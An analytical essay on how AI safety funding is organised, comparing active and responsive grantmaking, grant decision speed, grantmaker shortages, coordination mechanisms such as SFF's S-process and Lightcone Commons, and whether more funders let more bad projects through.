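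The agency can also check its work in a way that AI safety funders often can't. Anyone can compare a battery's cost with a target of $250 per kilowatt-hour, so a director who misses the target will find that hard to deny. Coefficient tells would-be founders that the outcome they want, avoiding a catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure. Some projects can be tested along the way, such as by staging a theft to test software meant to stop the theft of model weights. There is no equivalent test for a new policy institute, so the agency's experience is a much weaker guide to creating one.

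### How other young fields grew

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons in the history of philanthropy. He chose fields that had good historical sources and seemed similar to AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases more quickly and impressionistically. *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017) lists those other cases as cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the rise of neoliberalism, the rise of the conservative legal movement, geriatrics in the United States, and the environmental and animal protection movements.

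Bioethics grew quickly. The Rockefeller Foundation was one of several early funders of the Hastings Center, the field's first major institute. In 1971, the Kennedy Foundation paid to create the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 the share requiring one was 84%.

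Muehlhauser thinks bioethics funders did most of the obvious things, such as paying for centers, courses and fellowships, and "got lucky" in how much their funding achieved. American doctors had neglected medical ethics while new treatments and research scandals were making it urgent, so bioethicists were ready when courts and government commissions needed experts. Other funders can pay for similar fellowships and research centers, but they can't make the established experts in a field neglect a subject.

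The other cases don't favor one kind of funder. A small group of donors to the conservative legal movement criticized their own joint strategy, changed course and succeeded. Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mostly through many small funders. Some philanthropists in these histories were active and others passive, and Muehlhauser did not conclude that either approach generally worked better.

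For AI safety, these histories are evidence only about whether funding makes a field grow. Funding fellowships and institutes will probably bring in more people, as it often did in other fields. But a field can grow without becoming more useful. The rise in ethics courses, for example, doesn't show that doctors treated patients better. A funder who misjudges what AI safety needs could build many institutions around that mistake.

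### The price of recruiting founders

Suppose, as before, that creating an organization takes ten weeks of a grantmaker's time and a $1 million starting grant, while investigating an application takes one week and also leads to a $1 million grant. If staff time is the scarce resource, an attempt to create an organization has to do as much good on average as ten ordinary grants. If six in ten applicants would have found the money elsewhere, the attempt only has to do as much good as four.

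Later growth in the new organizations also narrows the gap. Suppose one in four goes on to receive another $10 million, after one more week of investigation. The average attempt then leads to $3.5 million in grants for a little over ten weeks of work, or about $340,000 a week, compared with $1 million a week for ordinary applications. On these figures, active grantmaking still directs only about a third as much money per week, so the projects it creates must be much better to make up the difference. Some attempts also fail before any grant is made. Kim describes grantmakers who persuade someone to apply, discover during the investigation that the person is a poor fit, and have to turn them down.

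People with ideas the funder didn't think of also lose out. After Coefficient closed its governance request, someone with an unfamiliar policy idea had one fewer place to send it. The more Coefficient relies on its own list of gaps, the less often it will hear from people who would list different ones, and their applications are one way for it to discover that its picture of the field is wrong.

Active grantmaking also makes funders judge their own projects. A grantmaker who chose the problem, wrote the outline and persuaded the founder to leave a job has strong reasons to see early setbacks as temporary. Stopping would mean admitting a personal mistake and letting down someone who took a risk at the grantmaker's request. A colleague who had no part in the project could decide whether to renew the grant. A separate funder would be better, because it would have no reason to protect the first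 funder's reputation, but this is only possible if another funder can afford to take over.

Defenders of active grantmaking reply that responsive funding also misses opportunities, because it supports only what applicants already want to do. There is some evidence for this. Peter Favaloro, a technical AI safety grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said his team was somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects it found when it looked for opportunities it was missing. For example, an open call for better incident reporting may attract nobody if the people who could build the system work in aviation safety and have never heard of the funder.

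The reply explains why a funder should recruit, but a shortage of applications can have other causes. If organizations drop plans they expect Coefficient to dislike, as Lewars has observed, Coefficient will receive few applications in those areas and may conclude that nobody wants to work on them. Hazell also regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that plausibly met its standard, or take too long to decide on them, mostly because the team lacked the staff to assess them. Muehlhauser may well be right about the gaps on his list, but filling them meant giving up some good projects that people had already proposed.

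### The right mix for each stage

When hardly anyone works on a problem, a funder can only guess at what is missing. Small grants for other people's ideas are a cheap way to find out. MATS began this way, when students thought there should be a summer program and a funder was willing to pay for one. Recruiting founders for large organizations at that stage would risk committing scarce people to an early and possibly mistaken view of the field.

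Active grantmaking becomes more valuable once people can name needed jobs that nobody is doing. Coefficient Giving compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. A funder doesn't need a theory of how to align superintelligence to see that AI could use both. Much of AI safety now seems to be at this stage, so Coefficient has good reason to recruit founders for these jobs. Its list of gaps is a poorer guide to new research ideas, so open applications should keep a larger share of the money there. Once a field has many strong organizations, they can spot gaps and start projects themselves, and funders can mostly go back to choosing among applications.

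Funders should keep some money available for unexpected ideas at every stage. ARPA-E gives its directors a lot of authority, but it also runs a broad call every three years. An ARPA-E official quoted by Executive Gov said this reveals "areas that we had no idea existed." In AI safety, other funders could take open applications while Coefficient concentrates on creating projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes nearly all its grants in response to applications, as far as Muehlhauser knows, and the Long-Term Future Fund considers applications all year. But the two funds together gave less than a tenth as much in 2025 as Coefficient gave to AI safety, so they could replace only a small part of what Coefficient might withdraw from open calls.

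## Are a few large funders faster?

Applicants want quick answers, but a field that is short of time also needs a lot of money to reach useful work each year, and a funder can do well on one and badly on the other. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, decides on small grants in about five days. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* reports 1,359 of these grants, worth $4.3 million in total, or about $3,200 each. At that size, placing $1 billion would take over 300,000 grants. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, but Kim reports that its evaluations regularly take months.

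### How long applicants wait

US federal science agencies usually take 9 to 12 months to review a grant application, according to the Institute for Progress's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023). When the pandemic began, leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could switch their existing grants to COVID-19. In April 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants to get money to such researchers within days.

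a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021) gives the founders' account. The application took less than half an hour, and the first applicants had a decision within 48 hours. Only scientists who ran their own labs and were already working on COVID-19 could apply. At least three reviewers read each application that won funding, but they didn't have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers were very keen on. In 2020 the program raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants.

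Fast Grants received over 6,000 applications, and its 20 reviewers worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, or between four and eight minutes per application. Reviewers could decide this quickly partly because the eligibility rules had already done much of the screening, and partly because many good projects were obvious, though they became less so with time. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* explains that the program made over 130 grants under the 48-hour limit, then extended the limit to 14 days in July 2020 because closer analysis had become more valuable. It later paused applications because it had more qualified applicants than it could fund.

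When the founders of Fast Grants surveyed recipients, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. The second figure is probably too high, since the founders think most of these scientists might have found money eventually. The founders' best guess is that some important work happened roughly six months sooner. They also acknowledge that Fast Grants did not bring vaccines any earlier.

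Fast Grants was a newcomer with dozens of donors, so its speed counts against the idea that fast funding requires a dominant funder. The dominant funder, the NIH, took between 200 and 600 days to decide on an ordinary application. But the NIH gave out far more money. IFP found that the National Science Foundation (NSF) made over 800 pandemic grants in 2020, worth $140 million, and peaked in May. The NIH didn't peak until September but spent about ten times as much over the year.

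The NSF was fast mainly because Congress lets NSF staff approve certain small grants without outside reviewers, usually in less than a month, while the NIH must seek outside review for most of its funding. Even so, one NIH program for COVID-19 tests funded successful applicants in an average of 35 days, because its outside reviewers worked on it full-time for little or no pay. IFP argues that quality didn't obviously suffer from these shortcuts, and lists successes such as the Johns Hopkins COVID-19 dashboard. But a list of successes doesn't show how many poor projects also got money.

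Several of the fastest AI safety funders are small. At Manifund, one regrantor controls each budget, so no committee has to meet, and Manifund can pay within days of a recommendation. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Manifund's *Find funding fast* also directs people in a hurry to BlueDot and to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). AISTOF is somewhat larger. It has raised over $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*.

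In BlueDot's own programs, larger grants tend to take longer. BlueDot's *Grants* lists a decision time of about four weeks for new projects seeking $20,000 to $200,000. The number of grants seems to matter less. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* shows that BlueDot was already aiming for five working days when it had given out only that amount.

| Program | Time to a decision | Size of grant |
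|---|---|---|
| NIH, ordinary application | 200 to 600 days | Varies |
| NSF grants without outside review | Usually under a month | Up to $200,000 or $300,000 |
| Fast Grants | 48 hours, later 14 days | $10,000 to $500,000 |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | About 5 days | Up to $20,000 |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | About 4 weeks | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Coefficient's grant to Jacob Tsimerman's institute | 12 days from first conversation | $10 million |

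A small funder can also be slow. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which will start with about $1 million. EA Funds wants the new fund to answer quickly, because applicants who can't get money in time may take a safer job or start a PhD. But it hasn't yet promised a decision time, and it warns that responses will be slower while the new team settles in.

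A large funder can move quickly, as the $10 million grant to Tsimerman's institute shows, but Coefficient chose that example itself, and it isn't typical. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity*, its biosecurity team closed a call for proposals on May 11, 2026, and aimed to answer every applicant by the end of June, about seven weeks later.

### How much the field can place in a year

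Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If those people have to place $1 billion a year, each must place an average of $17 million to $33 million. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2026) in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, told potential applicants to Coefficient that they would probably move over $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million.

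Those are large sums for one person to investigate. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on other work, such as hiring and advising grantees. In a 40-week working year, that would leave about 27 weeks for grants. A grantmaker who investigated one application in each of those weeks and gave $1 million to half the applicants would grant about $13 million a year. Between 30 and 60 such people would grant $400 million to $800 million. To reach $1 billion, they would need more colleagues, shorter investigations or bigger grants.

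Coefficient Giving has pursued all three. It has shortened its investigations, is hiring, and made most of its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026. In August it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Bigger grants let a funder commit money faster than recipients can use it. Only $108 million of Resolution's record grant is firm, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Much of the money will fund no research until Resolution has hired its researchers.

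A funder can grant record sums while its applicants wait longer. If 12 sound proposals arrive each month and the staff can investigate ten, 24 will be waiting after a year, and a new one will wait more than two months. The funder can let the queue grow, investigate less carefully, or refuse some proposals without a proper look. Hazell saw both long waits and refusals at Coefficient. Applicants for small grants are likely to fare worst, since staff who spend a week on a $20 million renewal grant 400 times as much money as they would by spending it on a $50,000 project. EA Funds says it is rarely practical for big funders to evaluate small grants or reply within weeks.

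Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's regrantors, doubts that there is a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and 50 on grantmaking, or 28 people for each grantmaker. If a typical organization has about ten people, each grantmaker would have roughly three organizations to look after. Many of the 1,400 work at AI companies or in government and need no grants.

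A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison is with everyone who could do useful work if funded. That is fair if grantmakers spend their time finding such people. Abramovitch countered that unspent money could equally mean that some grantmakers should leave and start the missing projects themselves. Aaron Scher, also in the discussion, thought the field had plenty of money but few obviously strong applicants. He argued that the value of hiring more grantmakers then depends mainly on whether active grantmaking works, and he had seen too little evidence that it does.

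### Why funders don't hire more grantmakers

Coefficient received over 1,500 applications for grantmaking and senior generalist roles in 2026, according to a rejection email that one commenter posted as proof that there was no shortage. Coefficient had earlier extended the deadline because too few people had applied. Both facts make sense if most applicants lacked the skills the job needs, but that leaves open how high the standard is and what is lost by keeping it.

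Hazell thinks the most severe shortage is of experienced people who can manage others and set a strategy. The organization can hire only so many graduates before it needs more managers. He adds that funders are cautious about giving new staff influence over large sums, because a busy manager can't easily check a grantmaker's judgment. Favaloro described a similar problem at Open Philanthropy, where a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical AI safety grants for a year or two. He said this was partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire.

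Some of the shortage is Coefficient's own choice. Muehlhauser says it regularly hires fewer people than planned because it won't take anyone below its standard. When a commenter asked why it didn't offer the runner-up a job, he said it sometimes does, but that weaker hires would use up managers' scarce time. Others found this hard to reconcile with his warning that money would otherwise sit unspent for a year.

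Whether the runner-up is worth hiring depends on how much value grants lose when they are delayed. Suppose this person would place $30 million a year, with each dollar doing 80% as much good as a colleague's. Training them takes up time in which their manager could have placed $10 million. With the hire, the field gets the equivalent of $24 million in good grants now, and the manager's $10 million goes out a year later. Without the hire, the manager's $10 million goes out now and the other $30 million goes out a year later. On these figures, hiring is better if a year's delay reduces the money's value by more than 30%. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years might readily accept that it does. The answer also changes if the runner-up would occasionally fund something harmful.

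Funders can get more done with the same staff by requiring fewer approvals. Coefficient now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and it has dropped other steps that caused delays, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. If those steps weren't improving decisions, some of the earlier delay wasn't due to a shortage of talent.

Funders could also investigate less thoroughly. Hazell said in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were demanding less rigor than a year earlier. Another commenter suggested using part-time outside reviewers, as many grant programs do, though it may be hard to find AI experts who are independent of the applicants. These changes would not help every rejected applicant, because Coefficient expects to keep refusing even some good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

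### Giving more to groups that funders already know

A funder that trusts an organization could give it more money. The blogger Scott Alexander, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. Following his suggestion would place $50 million with very little searching. Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. The groups therefore weren't neglected, but they may still have needed more money.

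Muehlhauser partly conceded the point when he said that some good groups were simply waiting in Coefficient's queue. The funder already knows and likes these groups, so the delay comes from its process. Abramovitch thinks renewals for well-known groups should need little more than a look at their plans. The Coefficient grantmaker who answered him said some renewals are very quick, while others take longer because staff help the group expand or make important hires.

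Conditional grants are a partial solution. Coefficient has already set conditions for Resolution's extra $52 million, so it can release the money without a new investigation. It could do the same for other trusted groups by agreeing in advance on how much more they'd get if they hired well. This wouldn't meet the whole need, since $50 million is only 5% of $1 billion, and an organization can't usefully double in size every year.

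### Authority, staff and the number of funders

Fast Grants, the NSF's small grants and Manifund were quick because few people had to approve each grant. A large funder can give its staff the same freedom and has far more money to give. Manifund's regrantors averaged about $150,000 each in 2025, so it would take about 6,500 of them to give out $1 billion. Manifund argues that regranting is easier to expand than a professional staff because it avoids much of the hiring, training and management. That may be true, but regrantors would need far bigger budgets and much more time to investigate if they were to give out sums like Coefficient's.

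Different funders can also supply quick money and large sums at different stages. Timaeus, for example, didn't have to wait for the largest funder before it could start. It got $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund a few months after its first regrants, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Coefficient's grants of $2 million and $1.5 million came in 2025.

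Merging several funders doesn't add grantmakers, though it can save time if the funders were investigating the same applicants. Merging also makes the field's capacity depend more on one employer's hiring. A second large foundation could set its own hiring standard and might hire some of the people Coefficient turns down. Hazell thinks Coefficient has probably hired too slowly at times, and that this mistake would matter less if Coefficient did a smaller share of the field's grantmaking.

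## Does coordination require a single funder?

If a second large foundation joined Coefficient, the two funders would have to keep track of each other. They might both pay for the same thing, both pass over a project that each would gladly help to fund, or each hold back, hoping the other will pay first. Supporters of concentration say a single funder avoids all of this.

### Duplication, gaps and the waiting game

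In the simplest failure, two funders each give a group the full $500,000 it needs. The group may find a use for the extra money, but probably a less valuable one. Duplication is harder to see when a donor gives to a group that Good Ventures would have funded in full, because the gift mostly frees Good Ventures to spend more on something else. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) complains that the fund's recommenders pay too little attention to this effect.

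A project can go unfunded when it is worth funding jointly but not alone. Suppose two funders each value a $1 million project as much as $700,000 of their other grants. Neither will pay the full cost, but if they split it equally, each would come out $200,000 ahead.

In the waiting game, either funder would pay alone if it had to. Say each now values the project at $1.5 million. A funder gains $0.5 million if it pays the full $1 million itself and $1.5 million if the other pays, so each has a reason to wait. Lightcone Commons contrasts this with for-profit investing, where investors want to be first because early money buys more equity. In charity, the last funder has the most money left for its favorite projects.

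| | Second funder pays | Second funder waits |
|---|---|---|
| First funder pays | They split the cost and gain $1 million each | First gains $0.5 million, second gains $1.5 million |
| First funder waits | First gains $1.5 million, second gains $0.5 million | Neither gains anything |

Each funder should wait if it is sure the other will pay, and pay if it is sure the other won't. When neither knows what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each pays half the time. A funder then expects to gain $750,000 whether it pays or waits, so it has no reason to change. But one time in four, both wait and the project gets nothing. If they agreed to split the cost, each would gain $1 million.

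The problem gets worse with more funders. If those who pay share the cost equally, the same calculation gives a 34% chance that nobody pays with three funders and 43% with ten. Real funders can talk to each other, and applicants who get nothing can ask again, so the usual result is probably delay, which is still a serious problem in a field that is short of time.

### What a single funder gains and loses

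A single funder doesn't have to wait for other funders' decisions, and it can check its own records before paying a group twice. But its teams still need to coordinate. In 2023, Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of two grant programs, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants, which had similar applicants but different recommenders. Lightspeed settled its amounts first so that SFF could take them into account and avoid over-funding the same groups (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Although the two programs shared a main donor, they needed much the same procedure as two separate donors would.

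Merging funders doesn't always close gaps either. In the $700,000 example, one funder might care about the project's effect on AI safety and the other about its effect on pandemic preparedness. A merged funder that kept only the first funder's priorities would still value the project at $700,000 and turn it down.

A lone funder also can't check its judgments against another funder's. If two funders investigate the same founder and disagree, both have a reason to look again. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI was making technical safety work more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making its own grants for that work.

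### How the S-process works

SFF's S-process lets several recommenders disagree without paying twice for the same thing. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing how much they value additional funding. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, each time assigning a small sum from one recommender's share to the applicant where that recommender now values more funding most, counting what the others have already given.

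The recommenders look at the result, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting. The amount of money each recommender directs depends on the funder's own curves.

A small example shows why the turns matter. Ana and Ben each allocate $200,000 between two applicants, a lab and a fellowship, in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much Ana and Ben each value the next $100,000 given to each applicant.

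| Next $100,000 | Ana: lab | Ana: fellowship | Ben: lab | Ben: fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If Ana and Ben gave without consulting each other, Ana would give $200,000 to the lab, and Ben would give $100,000 each to the lab and the fellowship. The lab would get $300,000 and the fellowship $100,000. In the S-process, Ana's first $100,000 goes to the lab. Ben also likes the lab best, but now that it has $100,000, he values another $100,000 there at only 4, so his money goes to the fellowship. The second round goes the same way, and each group ends up with $200,000. The total value rises from 23 to 24 by Ana's estimates and from 20 to 24 by Ben's.

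But Ana paid for the lab's entire grant, even though Ben valued the lab too. If she had understated her interest, Ben might have paid for some of it. Taking turns prevents double payment but still gives funders some reason to understate their interest.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its process favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. In 2025 it partly offset this by adding a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. This accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended that year. It also accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, presumably because many recommenders liked the group but few ranked it near the top.

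### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* (Oliver Habryka, 2026) opens a version of this process to many funders. Each funder ranks the projects it would support, names the evaluators it would defer to, or does both. When several funders want to make the same grant, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

Suppose one funder is giving $8 million and another $2 million, and both want to make the same $1 million grant. The first pays $800,000 and the second $200,000. The platform's standard 5% fee adds $40,000 and $10,000. If the larger funder thinks the project should get only $500,000, they split that amount $400,000 to $100,000. The smaller funder can then cover the other $500,000, bringing its own contribution to $600,000.

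Neither funder has to go first, but one can still save money by hiding its interest in a project. If the $2 million funder leaves the project off its list, the larger funder pays the whole $1 million, and the smaller one has $200,000 to spend elsewhere. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, says he thinks people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious.

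The rules partly support him. Whenever one funder changes its budget or priorities, the others can respond, and the round closes only when all of them approve. Funders then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars any that don't from future rounds. But it is hard to tell whether a funder really dislikes a project or is only pretending to, so the system still depends on a good deal of trust.

The rule also doesn't count money that funders give elsewhere. The tentative list for the first round had $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. If only those two wanted to fund a $1 million grant, Tallinn would pay about $667,000 and Moskovitz about $333,000, although Moskovitz gives far more to AI safety overall. A funder can reduce its share of popular grants by putting less money through the platform.

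Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on $10 million from others, which discouraged them from waiting for him to fund the round alone. Two anonymous donors on the list accounted for at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund for about $2 million each. Around 60% of the total came from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants, which Habryka had expected to total $15 million to $25 million. The recipients have had a few weeks at most to use the money, so it is too early to judge how well the funders chose. For now, it is more useful to count the grants that more than one funder was willing to support, because dividing the cost among funders only affects those grants.

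Habryka's rules also protect people who pay early. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into the budget. So paying first costs nothing if enough other funders later agree to fund the project, which removes much of the reason to wait.

### Matching and co-funding

A matching offer is a simpler way to deal with waiting. In the game above, the first funder could promise $500,000 only if the second pays the other $500,000. If the second believes this, it gains $1 million by paying and nothing by waiting. But the first funder would still rather pay the whole $1 million than see the project fail, and a second funder that knows this can refuse the offer and wait for the first to pay. A matching offer works best when something prevents the first funder from paying more.

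Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. A dollar from another donor can let such a group accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to make its grantees less dependent on it. Tallinn promised to add, for example, 50 cents, $1 or $3 for each dollar a group raised elsewhere. About $9.7 million of that year's recommendations were matching pledges. The algorithm scored groups higher if they accepted a match, because it counted the outside money as part of the grant's impact. That overstates the benefit if the other donors would have given anyway.

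*SFF is very suboptimal* calls the system a mess and suggests that most recommenders didn't really understand it. Lightcone Commons gives matches no special treatment and leaves evaluators to judge whether they make a grant more cost-effective.

For policy groups, the source of funding can matter as much as the amount. Coefficient argues that a right-of-center group benefits from recognizably right-of-center funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient considers outstanding. For these reasons, Coefficient usually advises other AI safety donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money. In October 2025 it was advising more than 20 of them.

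Coefficient estimates that the grants it finds for these donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, though it made this estimate while inviting more donors to work with it. The lower end is plausible for groups that cap their reliance on one source, since a gift that allows such a group to accept an equal amount from Good Ventures provides twice as much funding. A merged fund could not offer that benefit. In policy work, good coordination may require several visibly separate funders.

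Pooling raises fewer of these problems in technical research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raised £27 million for alignment research through its Alignment Project from governments, companies and philanthropies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Applicants could reach all of these funders through one process. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and led to 60 grants.

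### Facts that funders can't share

Funders can share applications fairly easily. Lightcone Commons imported recent ones from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. People who apply to the Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the organization Ought, also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Funders can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money.

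Private facts are harder to share. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* tells applicants with highly sensitive information to ask evaluators to contact them directly. This helps only with secrets that applicants are willing to disclose. A former colleague may tell one trusted grantmaker about a founder's misconduct but refuse to tell a dozen evaluators, some of whom may know the founder. Muehlhauser's unstated doubts about some groups that SFF's part-time recommenders had backed may rest partly on facts of this kind.

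A funder that lacks important facts about applicants can make serious mistakes. Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a serious hidden problem. A funder that knows about the problems supports 60 of the 80 sound applicants and none of the other 20. If the remaining 40 applicants go to a second funder, half of them have the problem. If the second funder assumes the rate is still one in five, it will badly underestimate the risk.

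The first funder could help by saying, without revealing its source, whether it refused a group because of a specific concern or because it lacked time. Other funders would then have to act on a warning they couldn't check, and a false rumor could make a group lose all its funders at once. A single organization can at least ask its own staff to question the source further. This is probably the hardest advantage for separate funders to recover.

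### Fees, time and shared opinions

On a $20 million round, Lightcone Commons' standard fee is $1 million, with $600,000 going to the platform and $400,000 to evaluators. Large funders pay a lower rate. A speaker in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a podcast with Habryka, says wealthy donors worry about an adviser taking even 5%, since that can mean many millions of dollars.

The fee looks small next to the cost of a standoff. In the waiting game, agreeing on a split raised the two funders' combined expected gain from $1.5 million to $2 million, and the fee on that grant would be $50,000. When only one funder wants a grant, the fee pays for evaluation and paperwork but not for coordination.

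Habryka estimates that a funder who brings an evaluator they trust could decide in two or three hours. Choosing among unfamiliar evaluators would take about 10 hours, and choosing projects directly would take about 50. He expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, then 20 to 30 hours each round.

These estimates may prove too low, as SFF's did. SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work in 2026, but Mowshowitz says he has consistently needed more, sometimes several times as much. Proposals rose from about 120 to about 200 in a year, and applicants wait five months after the deadline for a decision. SFF's staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals, and that over $8 million in faster advance grants had been approved in April and May. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise and aims to announce its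 recommendations about two months after the deadline.

Funders who share evaluators also rely on the same opinions, so one mistake can spread to many of them. Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round, including himself. Two were leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A third, Caleb Parikh, runs both the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, so two of the round's funders had the same head. Funders can reduce this overlap by bringing their own evaluators.

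For grants that several funders already want to make, a shared process probably provides most of the benefit of merging. It does less to fill gaps that nobody has noticed, because it mainly ranks projects that someone has already thought of. It also covers only a small part of the field's money. Four rounds of $20 million would distribute $80 million a year, compared with the more than $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Two or three large foundations could avoid most double payments by exchanging lists of planned grants every month. Formal rules for splitting costs become more useful when there are dozens of donors, too many to all contact one another directly.

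## Do more funders let more harmful projects through?

Even if funders split the cost of good projects to avoid paying for them twice, one funder can still pay for a project that all the others have turned down. Applicants with a bad idea can keep asking until someone says yes, and every new funder gives them another chance. This is the quality-control argument for having few funders, and its strength depends on how often funders make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

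### Approval by one or by all

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how judges' false positives and false negatives combine under two extreme arrangements. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any judge approves it. In a hierarchy, every judge has to approve it. A field with many separate funders resembles a polyarchy, while a foundation whose director can overrule a program officer's approval is a small hierarchy.

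*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to any number of judges, and to committees that need a set number of votes. Suppose each judge independently approves a project with probability *p*. With *n* judges, a polyarchy approves the project with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a hierarchy with probability *p*ⁿ.

Now suppose each funder approves a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Five independent funders will all reject a good project with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, so good projects almost always get funded. They will all reject a bad project with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so bad projects get funded 67% of the time. The table applies these probabilities to a field with 10 good proposals and 90 bad ones.

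| Who must approve | Chance for a good project | Chance for a bad project | Good projects approved, of 10 | Bad projects approved, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 70% | 20% | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| Either of two funders | 91% | 36% | 9.1 | 32.4 |
| Any of five funders | 99.8% | 67% | 10.0 | 60.5 |
| Both of two funders | 49% | 4% | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| At least three of five funders | 84% | 6% | 8.4 | 5.2 |
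| All of five funders | 17% | 0.03% | 1.7 | 0.03 |

Going from one funder to five adds about 3 good projects and 42.5 bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if the value of a good project is more than about 14 times the loss from a bad one. A believer in hits-based giving might happily accept those odds if a bad project only wastes its grant, but they look much worse if some of the bad projects do damage.

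Most of the benefit of adding funders comes from the second, who adds 2.1 good projects and 14.4 bad ones, or about 7 bad projects for each good one. The third adds 18 bad projects for each good one, the fourth 49 and the fifth 130. Someone who thinks a good project does 20 times as much good as a bad one does harm should therefore prefer five funders to one, but should prefer three to any other number.

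Giving the second judge a veto, so that both funders must agree, removes 2.1 good projects and 14.4 bad ones, the same numbers that letting either one act alone would add. The numbers match because both changes equal *p*(1 − *p*) for each type of project. If a good project is worth more than about 7 times the harm a bad one does, the second judge should be able to approve projects alone, and if it is worth less, the second judge should have a veto. Either way, two judges are better than one, provided the extra opinion isn't too expensive.

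Sah and Stiglitz treat the effort of evaluating projects as central. For these 100 proposals, one funder makes 100 evaluations. A colleague who checks only the approvals, and can veto them, makes 25 more. Five funders who each look at whatever the previous ones rejected make about 317 in total, and a committee of five makes 500. Of these ways to get a second opinion, a veto takes by far the least work, which matters in a field short of grantmakers.

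Whether adding funders is worthwhile also depends on the quality of the proposals. If half of the 100 proposals were good, going from one funder to five would add about 15 good projects and 24 bad ones, which would be worthwhile if a good project did more than 1.6 times as much good as a bad one did harm. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a better pool of projects justifies more independent judges.

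### Budgets, skill and shared information

The example gives every funder unlimited money. If every project instead cost the same and the field could afford only 25, one funder would back 7 good projects and 18 bad ones. Five funders who could each afford five projects, and who each picked at random from the unfunded projects they approved of, would back about 6 good ones and 19 bad ones. On these figures, dividing a fixed sum among more funders does little harm, since most of the extra bad projects in the table come with extra spending. But some harmful projects are cheap enough for a funder with a small budget to back.

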